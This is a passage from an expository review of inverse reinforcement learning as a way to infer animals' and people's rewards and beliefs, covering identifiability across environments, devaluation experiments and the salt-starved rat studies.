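a/(a + d) × (1 − (1 − a − d)ⁿ)

where a and d are the chances per step that food appears and disappears. With the true rates, this is 15 percent after one step, 27 percent after two and 37 percent after three. With the forager's beliefs, it is 20, 34 and 44 percent. If the forager presses as soon as the expected food is worth more than the cost of 0.3, it presses after two steps. A forager with true beliefs and the same cost would wait for three steps. But if pressing cost it only 0.25, it would also press after two.

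Wu and colleagues ran the method on 5,000 time steps of behavior and recovered parameters close to the forager's own. The remaining errors show the same kind of substitution. The fitted forager expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original, which would make it press more, but it also had a higher cost for pressing. In simulation, the fitted forager resembled the original in how often it took each action, where it spent its time and how long it waited between presses.

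Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce these errors. That is plausible for this forager, because the method estimates only about ten numbers and the lights provide extra evidence about beliefs. The method's assumptions remove the remaining ambiguity by setting the value of food to 1, which fixes the unit, and by limiting the other rewards and costs to those for pressing, walking and resting. If a real animal liked being near box 2 because it is darker there, the fit might wrongly attribute its behavior to a false belief about the food, much as with the tennis servers.

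In *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), Wu, Kwon and colleagues combined the method with a search for the inferred beliefs in neural activity. They tested this combination on an artificial neural network they had trained on a foraging task. According to Xaq Pitkow, one of the researchers, they recovered the properties of the network that implemented those beliefs.

Kwon and colleagues extended inverse rational control to continuous movement. In their task, an agent sees a "firefly" flash briefly and must steer to where it was, judging its own speed from the texture of the ground. An observer can't see the noise in the agent's senses, so the method averages over many versions of what the agent might have perceived. From 500 simulated chases, the method closely recovered the agent's rewards and its beliefs about its own movement. However, the simulated agents in both tasks belonged to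 the family of models that the researchers searched. The results show that the search works for such agents, but not whether any model in that family describes a real animal.

*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) applied a related method to people who used a computer mouse to follow a drifting blob. A person's cursor may lag because they see the blob poorly, find quick movements tiring or have a false idea of how the blob moves. The simplest of four models included only imperfect vision, and the other three added, in turn, imprecise hand movements, a penalty for effort and possibly false beliefs about the blob. Straub and Rothkopf assumed that people were trying to keep the squared distance from the blob small, so the fit measures the penalty for effort relative to that goal.

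In simulations, two minutes of tracking were enough to estimate how blurred a person's vision was, usually to between 20 percent below and 30 percent above the true value. For three real participants, Straub and Rothkopf could compare the estimates with the results of a conventional vision test that used the same blobs. With the faintest blobs excluded, the simplest model's estimate of blur was on average 3.5 times the test's result. The full model, which allows for effort and false beliefs, came closer, at 2.4 times.

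Under the full model, two of the three people also appeared to act as if the blob had momentum, which it didn't. The vision test can't confirm this, and nobody independently measured the cost of effort. In another dataset, people used a finger to follow a target whose movements ranged from small to large. Straub and Rothkopf fitted each model to four conditions and predicted the fifth, and the full model did best. This is a harder test than predicting more data from the same conditions, because a model with a wrong belief or cost may stop fitting when the target moves differently.

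### Checking a method on people with known goals

Researchers can tell a person what to pursue and then see whether their method finds it. Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, did this before applying their method to two monkeys. The task was to keep an unstable cursor on a screen for six seconds by moving one hand sideways. The cursor's velocity was

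λ × (x + p)

where x is the cursor's distance from the center, p is the hand's, and λ sets the difficulty. With the cursor 5 cm to the right and the hand 5 cm to the left, the sum is zero and the cursor stands still. If the hand moves to 6 cm on the left, the cursor drifts back toward the center.

A player can therefore try to keep the cursor at the center or keep it still wherever it is. Simulated players with these two goals succeeded about equally often, but they moved differently, so a player's movements reveal the goal better than the success rate does. A player who aims for the center keeps the cursor closer to the center but lets it move faster. Sadeghi and colleagues trained a classifier on simulated trials to identify a player's goal from the cursor's typical speed and distance from the center. On new simulated trials, it misidentified the goal about 6 percent of the time.

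The researchers then told six people to keep the cursor at the center and six others to keep it still. The classifier had not been trained on human data, but it assigned most trials in each group to the goal that group had been given. When the researchers applied it to the monkeys, one seemed mostly to keep the cursor still and the other mostly to keep it at the center. Six people who were given no instructions about strategy also differed from one another.

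This is better evidence than held-out prediction, because the researchers knew the goal from something other than the movements. But it covers only the two goals they tried. Many trials fell between the two, and Sadeghi and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the "ground truth". Instructions also can't help a classifier separate goals that differ only by potential shaping, because those goals lead to identical play.

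The successful check also shows that the method identifies what a person or animal is currently trying to do, whether they inherited the goal, learned it or were just told it. An experimenter had just told the twelve people their goals. The monkeys earned a reward for completing a trial, so keeping the cursor still and keeping it central were two ways of earning the same reward.

### Fitted rewards as summaries of motivation

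Many researchers who fit rewards want to know what motivates an animal now, and for that purpose the origin of the motive may not matter. A few goal maps can summarize thousands of choices in a form that people can understand. Ashwood and colleagues gave their program no information about which mice were thirsty, but it assigned the water port a high reward in the thirsty group and an ordinary one in the other. They suggest comparing changes in the fitted rewards with recordings of brain activity.

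Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, defend this type of inference for natural behavior, where no experimenter sets the goal. For example, people crossing rough ground take longer routes to avoid climbing up and down, and how much farther they will go depends on the length of their legs. A model that penalizes distance and changes in height could capture in a few numbers a trade-off that would not be obvious from a record of footsteps.

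Comparing animals also makes the ambiguity less harmful. If two animals have the same beliefs, patience and way of choosing, and live in the same environment, a difference between their policies must come from a difference in reward, though researchers may not know exactly what that difference is. The two groups of labyrinth mice don't quite meet these conditions, since only the thirsty mice had a water port.

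This defense is reasonable if the fitted reward is only meant to describe behavior, but a fitted policy describes the same behavior equally well, often with fewer assumptions. The main advantage of a reward is that it should also predict what the animal will do when its circumstances change, and a test in the original setting can't show whether it does.

None of these studies shows that a reward is innate, and some of the fitted rewards clearly aren't. The worms' preference for 20°C was learned, since worms come to prefer whatever temperature they were well fed at. A mouse may well have an innate reward for drinking when thirsty, but the fitted map rewards a particular dead end, which the mouse had to discover. The selection of similar trips also happened to exclude about the first 25 trips by each thirsty mouse, when it knew least about the labyrinth. The explore map could reflect inborn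 curiosity, or a habit that had been rewarded before.

Yamaguchi and colleagues come closest to proposing an innate component. They suggest that worms learn to head for 20°C, since only fed worms did it, and that following a constant temperature could be innate, since both fed and starved worms did it. But the two groups differed only in whether they had food, so anything they learned from the rest of their upbringing would appear in both. All the worms had lived at a single constant temperature, so they could have learned to follow one.

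## Observing the same animal in several environments

Two rewards that fit an animal's behavior equally well in one environment may predict different behavior in another. An observer who watches the animal in both can therefore rule out rewards that fit only one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse and can rebuild its maze.

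They illustrate the idea with an agent on a small grid that always takes a shortest path to a location x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a second location, y, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can reveal that y is rewarding too. In one layout, x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. The agent goes to y, so the observer learns something about how much y is worth compared with x.

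### Each environment adds equations

The formula for all the rewards that fit a softmax policy has one free number per state, the state's value. Suppose the observer has watched the animal in environments 1 and 2, and its reward was the same in both. The formula must then give the same answer twice, so

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(next state)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(next state)]

for every action a in every state s. The observer knows everything here except the values v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknowns. Once the observer has solved them for the values, the formula gives the reward.

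Adding a constant to the reward changes no choices, so behavior can determine the reward only up to a constant. Cao and colleagues proved that the two policies do determine it up to a constant if the environments or the discount factors differ enough, unless no reward fits both policies. In that case, the observer learns that one of the assumptions is false.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether two environments differ enough. The test puts the coefficients of v₁ and v₂ into a matrix and calculates its rank, the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. Small differences between the environments are often enough. On a simulated 10 × 10 grid, it was enough to replace the agent's moves with random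 ones 20 percent of the time in one environment and 40 percent in the other.

### The looping exit

The burrow and the field give four equations for four unknown values, so the rank has to be 3. The original burrow and the rebuilt one, whose exit loops back inside, together give a rank of 3.

Once the exit loops back to the burrow, using it and staying put lead to the same place, so any preference between them must come from the immediate reward. The difference in value between field and burrow can then be worked out from the original policy. Under that policy the animal left the burrow 71 percent of the time, which means that leaving was worth 0.9 more than staying. That advantage equals the immediate reward for using the exit, relative to staying, plus 0.9 times the difference in value between field and burrow.

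| | If the animal uses the looping exit 50% of the time | If it uses it 99.99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for using the exit, relative to staying | 0 | 9 |
| Value of the field minus value of the burrow, before the rebuilding | 1 | −9 |
| Reward for leaving the burrow | 0 | 9 |
| Reward for staying in the burrow | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for staying in the field | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for returning to the burrow | 1 | −9 |

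The first column describes the grazer and the second the bolter. The calculation doesn't use how often the animal stays in the field after the rebuilding, so the observer can check the answer against that frequency.

A smaller change to the burrow would also satisfy the rank condition, but it would make the two animals much harder to tell apart. Suppose the exit leads back inside only once in a hundred attempts. The grazer would then leave the burrow 71.0 percent of the time and the bolter 71.7 percent. In the field, the grazer would stay 71.2 percent of the time and the bolter 70.0 percent. An observer would need to see thousands of choices to distinguish them.

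Errors about what the actions lead to make this worse, because a small error can make redundant equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is certain to be identifiable if σ > ε√(2k) × γ, where σ is the second-smallest singular value of the matrix, ε is the largest error in the estimated transition matrices, and γ is the larger discount factor. σ is close to zero when the equations nearly repeat one another. For the full loop, the condition holds for ε up to about 0.077. For the exit that fails once in a hundred attempts, it holds only up to about 0.0025. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, the exit case needs roughly a thousand times as many observations.

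### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state. The agent never makes mistakes, and its rewards depend only on which state it is in. The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent stay in one state of a pair or switch to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst.

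In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there for good and a gamble. The gamble leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The experimenter can find this α for all the states at once by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the whole procedure takes about 21 environments.

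Experimenters can't move a mouse instantly from one place to another, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only move walls. An agent on a 10 × 10 grid got a reward of 10 in one square, 1 in each of five others and nothing elsewhere. A program chose the mazes one at a time. At each step, it picked from a random sample the maze that would rule out the most remaining possible rewards in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the largest error in the inferred reward for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The program needed 16 mazes to match that method's accuracy after 25. With a single maze, the best result they found had an error above 5, or more than half the largest reward.

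These results are encouraging, but 16 mazes is a lot for a mouse, which has to learn each one. The observer in these simulations also saw what the agent would do in every square, including those it would rarely visit.

### What more environments cannot reveal

These methods all assume that rewards depend only on the state, or on the state and action. If rewards can also depend on outcomes, no set of layouts is enough to identify them. For example, a bolter that gets its 9 for reaching the field, rather than for using the exit, would behave like the grazer in any burrow, because their rewards differ only by potential shaping. An observer who applied the table above would call both animals grazers because the method doesn't allow rewards for outcomes.

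A change in patience does separate them. An experimenter can make an animal act less patiently by ending each trial at random, which gives it less reason to care about later steps. If the trial has a 4 in 9 chance of ending after each step, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. At 0.5, the bolter chooses the field far more often than the grazer does. The experimenter has to know the original discount factor or infer it along with the rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 proof by Yao and colleagues that observing agents with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

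Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something the animal can't influence, such as the weather. Suppose keepers move an animal between two cages on alternate days, and γ is its discount factor per day. Adding c to its reward for each day in the first cage and subtracting c/γ for each day in the second changes none of its choices, because each bonus cancels the next day's discounted penalty. The keepers therefore can't tell which cage the animal prefers from what it does inside them, and would have to let it choose between the cages to find out.

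Limiting the reward to a short list of possible components can solve this problem. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm whose productivity varied for reasons outside its control. They couldn't identify the firm's reward from its investment decisions in two economies until they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. They then recovered the weights exactly. A biologist could do the same with a list of drives, but leaving a drive off the list could distort the estimates of the others.

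More environments also don't help an observer who has no idea how the animal turns rewards into choices. In every environment, an agent that minimizes its reward behaves just like one that maximizes the negative of that reward.

### An animal that has not noticed the change

The theorems also require the observer to know what the animal believes in each environment. Suppose the observer records the grazer's choices in the rebuilt burrow before the grazer has learned about the loop. The grazer still expects the exit to lead to the field, so it uses the exit 71 percent of the time, as the bolter would.

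An observer who thinks the animal understands the loop will attribute this preference to a reward of 0.9 for the act of using the exit. The remaining equations then give the log-probability reward, which is wrong for both animals. This reward fits the behavior in both burrows perfectly, so the check on the animal's choices in the field won't reveal the mistake.

The same thing happens with any change that an animal fails to notice. Its policy stays the same, and the log-probability reward for that policy fits its behavior in every environment. If the rank condition holds, this is the only reward that fits, up to an additive constant, even though it reflects only the animal's habits.

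The observer can wait until the animal has learned the new layout, but the animal's reward must not change in the meantime. This is hard to ensure, because an animal that spends days in a new maze may become hungrier, get used to the place or come to like parts of it. The observer could avoid the wait by comparing two animals that each know a different environment, but would then have to assume that both animals have the same reward, which may be what the observer was trying to find out.

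Even if this method works, it recovers the animal's current reward, including whatever the animal has learned to want. For example, a banker would probably pursue money in many different cities, even though the desire for money is learned.

### Inferring beliefs from known rewards

An observer who knows the rewards can reverse the method and infer the beliefs. There are more unknown beliefs than choice probabilities, so the observer needs to see the animal's policy under several known reward functions. Inferring the four beliefs about the burrow and the field requires at least two reward functions, and a problem with ten states and three actions requires at least 14.

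The study of tennis servers, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), had only one environment. It took winning the service game as the reward, and had to limit the form that a server's beliefs could take. The data recorded whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body. If players mixed these directions as game theory predicts, every serving strategy would give the same chance of winning the game. Anderson and colleagues rejected this prediction and calculated strategies that would significantly improve most elite servers' chances.

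It isn't clear how much false beliefs are needed to explain servers' behavior. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to the theory, though women's were somewhat less so. Where servers fall short, they may have accurate beliefs but be unable to work out the best strategy from them.

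Beliefs are easier to infer from an agent that can pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an observer who knows the goals can recover a world model from the agent's behavior alone. Their method gives the agent a choice between two ways to succeed. For example, the agent might succeed if an action works at most 10 times in 50 attempts, or if it works more than 10 times, and its first move shows which of these it is aiming for. The observer changes the threshold until the agent switches, which shows roughly how often the action works. If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

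√(2P(1 − P) / ((m − 1)(1 − δ)))

where m is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall below the best possible, as a fraction. With P = 0.5, m = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11.

This version recovers how the environment really works, which a capable agent must have learned. Richens and colleagues note that the same method recovers the agent's own world model, including any false beliefs, if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. They also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

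In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked well even though every trained agent failed completely at some goals. But these agents accepted a new goal as an instruction, whereas a mouse would need training for each one, and its beliefs might change in the process.

A third approach, described in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), is to train a network on examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind it, then use the network to infer rewards from new behavior. The observer doesn't have to assume how agents make choices, or even that they choose well. The paper proves that with enough data the method makes the best possible guess, as long as the new behavior is of the same kind as the training examples.

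The best guess can still be wrong. If half the training examples came from grazers and half from bolters, all living beside the same field, the guess with the smallest average squared error would be a reward of 4.5 for leaving the burrow, while the true reward is 0 for the grazers and 9 for the bolters. A biologist would also need training examples from animals whose innate rewards were already known.

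### Food as a known reward

Biologists can control how much food or water an animal gets, so these are the obvious candidates for a known reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how an experimenter could use a known reward to measure an intrinsic one. The agent has a fixed intrinsic reward, to which the experimenter adds a known reward. In every state except a reference state, where the total reward is 0, the agent can stay or go to the reference state. The experimenter adjusts the added reward for staying until the agent is indifferent between the two. The state's intrinsic reward is then the negative of the added reward.

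For example, if a rat stays in a cold box for five pellets a minute but leaves when the rate drops to four, its dislike of the cold offsets the value of between four and five pellets a minute. The pellets also supply a unit of measurement, which rebuilding the maze can't do for an animal whose noise level is unknown. But the experimenter knows only the number of pellets, not how much the rat values each one, and so still can't compare one rat's dislikes with another's.

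The value of a pellet also changes during a session. Under the drive-reduction formula with the exponents used earlier, an animal with a food deficit of 4 gets a reward of 2.80 from the first unit of food, 2.37 from the second, 1.83 from the third and 1.00 from the fourth. An experimenter who counts these units as equal will overestimate the value of the later ones. Small portions and short sessions reduce this problem.

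An experimenter can also learn about an animal's beliefs by moving food around and seeing how the animal's choices change. The animal's other rewards are still unknown and also affect its choices, but they matter less if the animal is very hungry and the amounts of food are large. The experimenter then learns more about the animal's beliefs but very little about its other drives.

### Predictions that need no unique reward

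Predicting an animal's behavior in a new environment may not require identifying its reward. The prediction is safe if every reward that fits the behavior observed so far leads to the same policy there. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this condition, which holds exactly when the animal's policy in the new environment couldn't narrow down the reward any further.

They simulated an agent on a grid where the wind pushed it one square at each step. The agent couldn't influence the wind, so no number of environments could identify its reward. But after they had observed the agent in four environments with different mixtures of wind directions, every reward that still fit its behavior gave the same policy for any other mixture. They also simulated a firm and, without identifying its reward, correctly predicted its investment in a third economy, where shocks to productivity were 15 times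 as large as in the more volatile of the first two.

The grazer and the bolter that is rewarded for reaching the field are another case. An observer who knows that an animal is one of these two, and knows its patience and beliefs, can predict what it will do in any burrow as long as its patience stays the same. To predict what it would do with more or less patience, the observer has to find out which of the two it is.

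## Changing an animal's bodily state or the worth of an outcome

Animals need time to learn a rebuilt maze, and their rewards may change while they learn. Another type of experiment keeps the maze the same and changes how much something in it is worth to the animal, for example by feeding the animal until it is full. The animal's knowledge of what its actions lead to stays the same, so a sudden change in behavior suggests that its rewards have changed.

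Such an experiment could tell the grazer from the bolter. Suppose the grazer's reward in the field comes from eating grass, and someone feeds both animals until they are full. If the grazer expects to stay full, the field is now worth no more to it than the burrow, so it goes there only 50 percent of the time. The bolter likes leaving the burrow, hungry or not, so it still chooses the field 71 percent of the time. Feeding the animals removes only the grazer's reward, so it can tell them apart where putting nuts in the burrow couldn't.

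The test has to come before the animal can learn anything new. A rat that has often pressed a lever for pellets may press out of habit, without anticipating the pellets. If the pellets have become disgusting and the lever still delivers them, even this rat will soon stop, because each press has a bad result. Experimenters therefore run the test without delivering any pellets, which psychologists call testing in extinction. Rats gradually stop pressing when no pellets come, whether or not the pellets have lost their value, so experimenters also need a comparison group whose pellets have kept their value.

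### A craving the rats had never felt

Every rat has been hungry and thirsty, so it may have learned from experience what food and water are worth in those states. But laboratory animals almost never experience sodium deficiency, because their food contains plenty of salt, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) notes.

Earlier researchers had found that rats short of sodium drink more of an almond or banana flavor that once came with salt, and return to places where they had tasted salt. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, asked whether a lack of sodium could also make rats seek out something they had learned to avoid. In their experiment with 12 rats, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted salt solution, about three times as salty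 as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever, with its own sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and nothing followed the third. Pressing the levers had no effect.

After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with the hormone deoxycorticosterone and with furosemide, which makes the kidneys excrete sodium. Together these drugs mimic the brain signals of sodium deficiency. The next day, the levers appeared without any squirts.

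The rats approached the salt lever the first time it came out, and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever hardly changed, and they kept ignoring the third lever. Over 80 percent also responded to the salt lever with the tongue and paw licking that rats show when something tastes good.

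The rats tasted the strong salt solution again only after this, and they showed 40 times as many of these pleased reactions to it as on any earlier day. Five days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever partly repelled them again. They had liked the solution the last time they tasted it, so they weren't simply acting on their latest experience.

The rats had learned that the lever meant salt, but apparently not that salt is good when sodium is low, because they had never tasted strong salt in that state. The only value they had learned for the lever was negative, so a stored value would have kept them away. A general effect of the drugs, such as excitement, should have made the third lever more interesting too.

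The simplest explanation is an innate reward that depends on both the taste and the state of the body. The drive-reduction formula for meals has this form. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies a drive function of this type to sodium appetite. *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation of sodium appetite* (Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding that also fits this explanation. Sodium-depleted rats at first responded eagerly to salt solution infused into their mouths. Some later stopped abruptly, but only after they had received enough sodium to replace what such rats typically lose.

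An inborn expectation could also explain the salt lever's appeal. The rats' only innate reward may be for restoring their sodium level, and they may be born expecting a salty taste to lead to that. Wiewiora proved that an inborn expectation and an innate reward can produce the same behavior. The rats had no chance to find out whether the taste would bring relief before they approached the lever, so the first encounter can't separate the two explanations, though it does show that something about the value of salt was unlearned.

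### How an innate reward could reach a lever

Evolution can't have given rats an innate response to a metal lever that predicts salt. Zhang and colleagues describe the change in the lever's value with a formula:

value now = r + log κ + γ × (value of the next state)

Here r is the learned value of the salt and κ represents the body's current state. In the state where the rat learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If r is −2 and the next state is worth 0, the lever's value starts at −2. When salt appetite raises κ to 100, log κ becomes about 4.6 and the lever's value rises to 2.6. The formula reproduces the switch but doesn't explain it, and it works only if something in the brain registers that this lever predicts salt. Otherwise κ would raise the value of the other levers too.

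In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) conclude that the rats must have predicted the taste itself and worked out its new value. The rats' only memories of strong salt were unpleasant, so a remembered value would have been wrong. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that nobody could fully explain how the rats did this. One simple possibility, which goes back to Ivan Pavlov, is that the lever might come to activate the parts of the brain that respond to salt, so that the rat reacts to the lever somewhat as it would to the taste. They also cite evidence that rats without a neocortex can still adjust what they have learned when they develop a new salt appetite, which fits a mechanism deeper in the brain.

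In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes explains the result with the Thought Assessors, learned predictors that send their output to the brain's inborn circuits. One of them learns to predict salt when the lever appears, and it makes the same prediction before and after the injection. An inborn circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem combines this prediction with the body's sodium level. If sodium is low and salt seems imminent, the circuit sends a signal that makes the rat's current idea, such as going over to the lever, attractive. The genome has to specify only the rule about salt, because the rat learns the connection between salt and the lever.

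Alternatively, the brain might calculate its true reward for situations it only imagines. Byrnes argued against this in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), which the 2024 essay replaces. The true reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, circulating hormones and several brain regions, and the brain can't easily run all of these on an imagined situation.

All these accounts include an unlearned response to salt, but Byrnes also considers one that doesn't. The rats may have been slightly short of sodium now and then, and their ordinary feed probably tasted a little salty. They could have learned that salt is better at such times and generalized this to the strong solution. Byrnes thinks this is less likely but worth checking. The rats would have had to generalize a long way, from faintly salty feed to a liquid that had disgusted them at least 50 times.

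### Devalued food and habits

Experimenters can also lower the worth of a food by making an animal ill after it eats some, so that it develops an aversion to the taste. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food from the lever and others an aversion to the free food. In a test without any food, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others.

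Pressing had never made these rats ill, so they must have combined their new dislike of the food with their knowledge that pressing produced it. Psychologists call such an action goal-directed. The result also rules out the log-probability reward, an explanation that a record of lever presses would allow. Under that reward the rat simply enjoys pressing, so it would have gone on pressing as before.

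Adams found that devaluing the outcome reduces rats' lever pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training, as Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) recount in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. The usual explanation is that extensive training turns pressing into a habit, which no longer depends on any expected outcome. This test cannot distinguish a rat with such a habit from one that enjoys pressing levers.

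It can also be hard to tell whether an action is a habit or the manipulation failed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the outcome hasn't lost enough of its value, researchers may mistake people's goal-directed actions for habits. Habits have also been hard to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five experiments in which long training failed to produce them.

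A gentler method is to let the animal consume one outcome until it wants no more. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for a flavored drink. They had 45 minutes of access to that flavor before one test and to a different flavor before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavor they had worked for than after drinking the other one. They drank similar amounts on both days, so general fullness can't explain the difference.

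These experiments show which outcome an animal is working for, but not whether the reward for that outcome is innate. For example, a person might stop working for banknotes after learning they were counterfeit, even though people learn to want banknotes rather than being born wanting them.

### Rats that had to taste the food first

The rats in the salt experiment acted on a value they had never experienced, but in many experiments where rats have to work for an outcome, they don't do this. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes a study in which Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action produced sugar solution and the other produced food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and tested them without giving them either reward. The rats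 favored the action that had produced the drink only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty.

Balleine found the same with a change from hunger to fullness, and Lopez and colleagues with a change from thirst to no thirst. They let 32 rats drink a flavored solution, half of them while thirsty and half while not. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for it. In the test, the lever produced nothing:

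| State when the rat first drank the solution | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The last group pressed reliably less than the other three, which did not differ reliably from one another. The rats in the third row weren't thirsty, but they had only ever tried the solution when thirsty, and they worked for it as hard as ever. Dickinson and Balleine call the missing step incentive learning, in which an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a particular state by consuming it in that state.

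When the lever produced the solution again, the rats that weren't thirsty pressed at 71 to 77 percent of their training level, and the thirsty ones at 85 to 96 percent. The change of state had therefore altered the reward, but an observer who saw only the third group's earlier test might have concluded that the reward for this drink didn't depend on thirst.

Balleine also noticed that the answer depended on the action recorded. Byrnes reports that rats trained while hungry pressed the lever often when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to the food tray. Rats trained while full seldom pressed the lever when they were hungry, but often opened the flap. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer a strong reward for food from one action and a weak one from the other, in the same animal on the same day.

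### Why salt seemed to need no tasting

Dayan and Berridge suggest that the difference lies in what the rats had learned to predict. In a Pavlovian experiment, such as the one with the salt lever, the outcome comes whatever the animal does, while in an instrumental experiment the animal has to act to get it. They argue that the brain may evaluate outcomes differently in the two cases, and that only instrumental evaluation requires the animal to taste the outcome in its new bodily state.

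A proposal by Daw, Niv and Dayan requires only one store of knowledge. The rat's planning system may estimate the new value correctly but with high uncertainty, because the bodily state is unfamiliar. If the more certain system controls behavior, the rat acts from habit until it tastes the food and the uncertainty falls. Pavlovian predictions may be less uncertain because they don't depend on whether an action works, so they can override old values sooner.

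Byrnes puts more weight on delay. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew. In the instrumental experiments, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the tray and open a flap. Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily events such as tasting salt fade quickly when other steps must come first, so they never reach the inborn circuit when the rat is only thinking of pressing. Predictions of general value extend further ahead, but the rat has to learn them from experience.

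Dickinson once had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt queasy only when he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had the aversion all along, but it didn't affect his plan until he was close to the fruit. Byrnes added in 2026 that this account is too simple, because after such a morning even thinking about watermelon when none is nearby can make a person queasy.

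The flap results favor Byrnes's explanation over a simple division between Pavlovian and instrumental learning, since opening a flap is as much an action as pressing a lever. The smell of food behind the flap could also explain the results, but Byrnes reports that a more careful study in 1995 again found that incentive learning mattered less for nearly immediate outcomes. The division could still hold if approaching food is itself a Pavlovian response.

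Rats sometimes press a lever more when they become short of sodium, without tasting salt first, which is an apparent counterexample. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas, some rats got access to salt water by pressing a lever, while plain water became available by itself. Others had to press for plain water, while salt water became available by itself. When the experimenters induced a salt appetite, both groups pressed equally often. Their pressing therefore didn't depend on knowing that it led to salt. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself reminded the rats of salt and made them eager to do something, and the lever was the obvious thing to do.

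Earlier experience can also make incentive learning look unnecessary. When other researchers repeated the thirst experiment with a weaker sugar solution, the rats adjusted immediately. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that weak sugar solution tastes like water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. An experimenter who didn't think of this might have concluded that the rats had inborn knowledge about sugar solution.

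An immediate change in behavior is evidence of an innate reward only if the animal has had no relevant experience, and the lack of an immediate change is weak evidence against one. Rats very probably have an innate reward for drinking when thirsty, but it didn't affect their lever pressing until they had tasted the solution while thirsty.

### Illness goes with taste

Taste aversions also show that animals don't learn all associations equally easily. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavored water from a spout that set off a light and a clicking noise with every lick. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Later they tested the flavor separately from the light and noise. The rats made ill avoided the flavor but readily drank plain water with the light and noise. The shocked rats did the opposite.

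All these rats had experienced the flavor, light and noise together, so the records of what came before the punishment can't explain why they learned to avoid different things. They seem to have been predisposed to connect illness with taste, and pain with sights and sounds. The man who ate the bad mussels shows the same bias if he avoids shellfish but is happy to return to the restaurant.

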